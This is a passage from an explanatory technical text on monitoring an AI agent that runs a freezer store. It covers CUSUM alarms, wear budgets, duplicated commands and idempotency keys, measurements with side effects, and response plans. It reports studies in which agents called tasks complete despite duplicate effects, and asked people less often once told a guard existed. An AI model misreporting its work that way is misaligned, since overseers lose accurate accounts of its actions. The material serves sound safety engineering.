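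A high gain creates the opposite problem for an alarm. When the twin corrects itself by half of each residual, each prediction starts from an estimate that already includes most of the drift. The residual then settles at 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 °C, which is too small to notice among sensor errors of 0.5 °C. The estimate is right, but the residual doesn't reveal that the coil is frosting over. The monitor should therefore also compare the sensor with a second forecast that runs for a day without corrections. The walking robot's thermal model ran without corrections for almost three hours with small errors. A store's forecast would need to be tested separately to find out how long it stays reliable.

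Neither forecast will reveal that the store is warming if the sensor is stuck at a normal value, because the residual stays small. A working sensor with this much noise rarely gives the same reading for an hour, so a run of identical readings is an easily checked warning sign.

### An alarm for small, persistent shifts

Suppose a door seal fails and the air stays 0.5 °C warmer than forecast. The sensor's noise is also 0.5 °C, so no single reading proves anything. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

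*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *C*ₜ > *h*.

Here *r*ₜ is the latest residual, *k* is an allowance that the monitor subtracts each time, and *h* is the threshold. With no shift, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. For a given rate of false alarms, no other allowance detects that shift sooner. The store therefore uses *k* = 0.25 °C, with a threshold of 2 °C. These invented readings begin just after the seal fails:

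| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (°C) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Sum (°C) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 1.50 | 1.55 | 2.10 |

Each reading adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 °C on average, so the sum takes about eight readings, or two hours, to pass 2 °C.

The price is false alarms. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes the average number of readings before an alarm for many settings, measured in units of the noise. Converted to the store's units, its figures for an alarm that looks only for warming are:

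| Threshold | Time to detect 0.5 °C | Time to detect 0.25 °C | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1.6 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.2 days |
| 2.0 °C | 2.1 hours | 6.7 hours | 3.5 days |
| 2.5 °C | 2.6 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.7 days |
| 3.0 °C | 3.1 hours | 12.8 hours | 27 days |

If the monitor also checks for unexpected cooling, false alarms at the 2 °C threshold come twice as often, once every 168 readings, or 42 hours.

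A threshold of 2 °C is probably too sensitive for the store. If someone probes a pack after every alarm, at 3 euros a check, false alarms cost about 314 euros a year at 2 °C and 41 euros at 3 °C. The higher threshold detects the failed seal an hour later, but air that is 0.5 °C too warm raises the food's core temperature by only about 0.02 °C in that time. People also stop answering an alarm that is usually wrong. The lower threshold would be worth the extra false alarms for an effect that does damage in an hour.

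A plain limit at three times the noise, here 1.5 °C either way, is much slower than a CUSUM to detect small shifts. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift the size of the noise, while a CUSUM with the store's 2.5 °C threshold takes 10. The plain limit is slightly faster for a sudden shift of three times the noise, at 2.0 readings against 2.6, so engineers often run both.

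These figures hold only if successive errors are independent. In a store they often aren't, because one open door raises several readings in a row, and false alarms will then be more frequent than the tables show. The builder can count the false alarms by running the alarm for a month while the old thermostat still controls the temperature.

### Wear that the temperature alarm misses

Suppose the ordinary thermostat starts the compressor 60 times a day and the agent's schedule starts it 100 times. A compressor that lasts 100,000 starts would wear out in 2.7 years instead of 4.6. The air temperature could match its forecast throughout, so the CUSUM would stay near zero. As the compressor weakens, the thermostat runs it for longer so that the air still reaches its target, and the temperature data might show no sign of wear until the motor fails.

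The start counter in the register solves the first problem, but only if the monitor compares its count with a fixed budget rather than last week's figure. If the budget is 1,800 starts a month, 100 a day will use it up on day 18, yet a comparison with last week will show no change if last week also had 100 a day. Gradual wear can go unnoticed in the same way if someone refits the twin every month, because each refit makes the wear part of the baseline. An engineer should therefore keep the original measurements of a new compressor, such as how long it takes to cool the room by one degree, and repeat the test twice a year.

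### Commands that take effect twice

When a command times out, the agent doesn't know whether the request was lost, only the reply was lost, or the request is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine models handle this in 25,930 runs with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger hidden from the agent recorded every effect, so Li could count duplicates without relying on the agent's report.

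The six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5 per cent of runs when only the reply was lost, because they checked whether the command had taken effect before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the rate was 56 per cent, because the models checked, found nothing and sent the command again, and then both copies took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74 per cent. In that case the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

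Better reasoning can't solve the late-request problem. Li proves this by comparing two cases. In one, the request never arrives, so an agent that reliably finishes its task must resend it within some time *T*. In the other, the request arrives later than *T*. The agent has seen the same evidence in both cases until then, so it resends the request in both.

Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99 per cent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84 per cent, and the average run took 50 minutes. *Idempotency keys* work better. The agent attaches a unique label to a command and reuses it on every retry, and the service carries out a command with that label at most once. In a comparison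 with four models, offering keys on every command cut the rate of duplicates from 61 to 9 per cent for late requests and from 74 to 7 per cent for double delivery. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Extending these results to equipment is an inference, but the mechanism is the same. Setting a freezer to −18 °C twice has the same effect as setting it once, but sending "defrost for 20 minutes" twice heats the cooling coil for 40 minutes, and sending "lower the set-point by 2 °C" twice lowers it by 4 °C. A current sensor on the defrost heater can show whether a defrost has begun, but it can't detect a command still waiting in a queue. The controller should accept idempotency keys or refuse a second defrost within six hours, and client software should not retry such commands automatically. In Li's tests, automatic retries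 cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72 to 50 per cent.

Even a set-point command can do harm if it arrives late. Suppose the agent writes −14 °C, gets no reply, and then writes −18 °C instead. If the older command arrives second, the store warms toward −14 °C. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because it only blocks repeats of the same command, and these are two different commands. The controller also needs to reject any command older than the last one it carried out.

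The agent's own report is little help in finding duplicate commands. In 90 per cent of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Being able to check a command's result could also make agents less careful. The strongest models duplicated 28 to 31 per cent of commands when they could look up the result, but only 13 per cent when they couldn't, because then they usually asked a person.

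### Measurements that change the world

Taking a measurement can also do harm. Probing a pallet lets in warm air, and opening a sample pack to look for ice crystals uses up the pack. Software usually labels measurement requests read-only because they change nothing in a database, so a client might not ask anyone to confirm them.

*Seen Is Set in Stone* tests whether language models can detect when looking at something would rule out a later action. An agent in a short story can read records and then travel back in time to change an event, but whatever it has read stays true. For example, if it looks at a photo showing that a dragon costume never left the hall, it can no longer go back and load the costume onto the van. In 30 stories with a record like this, the best plan is to leave that record unread.

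| Model | Read the trap record | Read it when notes named what each record would fix in place |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 81% |

A vaguer reminder on every record, saying only that reading it could make some changes impossible, worked about as well for the three middle models, which then read the trap in 1 to 6 per cent of runs. Making the same point once, in the rules, cut their trap readings by only a third to a half. The stories are artificial, and nobody has tested whether a reminder in the description of each measuring tool would work as well. Effect hints in function descriptions made no measurable difference in Kovalenko and Redchych's tool-calling benchmark.

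In the store, one measurement can trigger more. When an agent responds to a residual by asking for a probe reading, opening the door to take it warms the air, which increases the residual and prompts the agent to ask again. The effects register should therefore list measurements as well as commands, and the monitor should ignore residuals for a set time after someone opens the door. A limit of a few requested probe readings a day would stop the cycle even if these measures failed.

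### Surprise as an alarm

Some agents carry a learned world model that predicts their next observation, and a builder could use its prediction errors as an alarm that needs no register. A common measure is *Bayesian surprise*,

KL[ *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*) ],

where *h* is the agent's history, *x* the new observation and *z* the model's internal description of the situation. The formula measures how far the observation moves the model from what it expected. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, found in driving and robot simulators that surprise rises as sensor noise does.

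Their system then discards the readings that surprised it. With several sensors, it keeps the set that causes the least surprise, and with only one, it can reject the reading and act on its own prediction. This preserved performance when they corrupted the sensors, and in their tests with several sensors, at least one always stayed clean. Discarding surprising readings is the wrong response to an omitted effect. If a test-pack probe reads −11 °C while the air sensor, the power meter and the model all indicate an ordinary evening, the system would ignore the probe because it disagrees with the rest.

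Surprise is also a poor measure of harm. *FARM* (2026) points out that an unfamiliar scene does not always mean failure, and that a robot can stay confident while making no progress. A new lamp in the store could surprise a camera-based model, while a schedule that has been wearing out the compressor every day for a year would not. *FARM* trains a small network to turn a world model's internal state into a score for failure, which is closer to what a monitor needs. But such a network presumably has to learn from examples of failure, so someone would first have to record which evenings ended in thawed food. Until then, a surprising reading is a good reason to measure again, but not to delete the original reading.

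### Responding to a mismatch

An alarm protects the food only if somebody or something can act on it in time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) measures detection delay from when the hazard begins, as judged from outside the system, to the first alert that someone can act on, so an email that nobody reads until morning doesn't count.

The store's owner can work out how much time there is. Suppose the breaker trips and the air quickly warms to 0 °C. Food at −18 °C reaches the −15 °C limit after

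20 × ln(18/15) ≈ 3.6 hours.

If the plain limit raises an alarm at the next reading and an engineer takes two hours to arrive, more than an hour remains to reset the breaker or move the stock. If the engineer takes four hours, the store needs a second person nearby or a backup compressor, because a faster alarm wouldn't save enough time.

Each row of the register needs its own response, which an engineer chooses in advance, because a response that is safe in one case can cause harm in another. Stopping a freezer thaws its contents, even though stopping is often the natural response to trouble. Holding the last command is safe only if that command is safe to continue, and a command to keep the freezer at −14 °C is not. Cruise's taxi dragged a woman along the road by carrying out a response that suits most side impacts.

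| Mismatch | Response | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| No reply to a defrost command | Hold further commands, check the heater current and call an engineer if the result is unclear | A retry defrosts twice |
| Air warmer than forecast, compressor running | Return to −18 °C and ask for a probe reading | Holding −14 °C lets food keep warming |
| Air warmer than forecast, no compressor current | Call an engineer at once | A new set-point does nothing |
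| Air sensor repeats one value | Hand control to a thermostat with its own sensor | The agent acts on a false reading |
| Supply cable near its limit | Pause the charging vans first | Returning to −18 °C adds to the load |

The monitor, not the agent, should carry out these responses, and the independent cut-outs should work even if the monitor fails. After returning the set-point to −18 °C, the monitor should hold it there until a person clears the alarm. If it handed back control as soon as the air looked normal, the set-point could swing back and forth, causing extra compressor starts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also describes a way to detect a failed repair. When the CUSUM started at half its threshold after a restart, detecting a shift took an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while the interval between false alarms fell only from 465 readings to 430.

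What the builder tells the agent about the monitor can also affect how the agent behaves. Li gave agents a software guard that announced it would check before any repeated command. With the guard, the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked a person about late requests fell from 12 to 3 per cent, and its duplicates rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the guard couldn't detect late requests either. So the agent's instructions should describe the monitor as a backup with known gaps, or not mention it.

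### Returning a mismatch to the register and the simulator

When an alarm is real, an engineer first has to decide what kind of error it revealed. If a second thermometer shows that the sensor has drifted, the sensor needs calibrating. A frosted coil means that a parameter has changed, so the simulator needs a new fit. If the air warms only on evenings after a lorry has come, the model leaves out the delivered pallets, and refitting its existing parameters won't fix that.

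Refitting a twin should wait until someone has found the cause of the residual, because automatic fitting can hide an omitted effect. If the twin has no variable for warm pallets, fitting may account for the extra heat by raising the estimate of frost on the coil. The residual then disappears, the alarm stops, and the next warm delivery looks normal.

The engineer then adds the effect to the register, along with the delay observed in the store, a sensor that would have detected the effect sooner, and a response. The engineer also adds a variable to the simulator for the temperature and mass of each delivery, and reduces the agent's authority by one step until it passes new paired-world tests that include this variable. The engineer should not use readings from the incident to fit the simulator. When started from the hour before the lorry arrived, the revised simulator should predict the warming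 that the old one missed.
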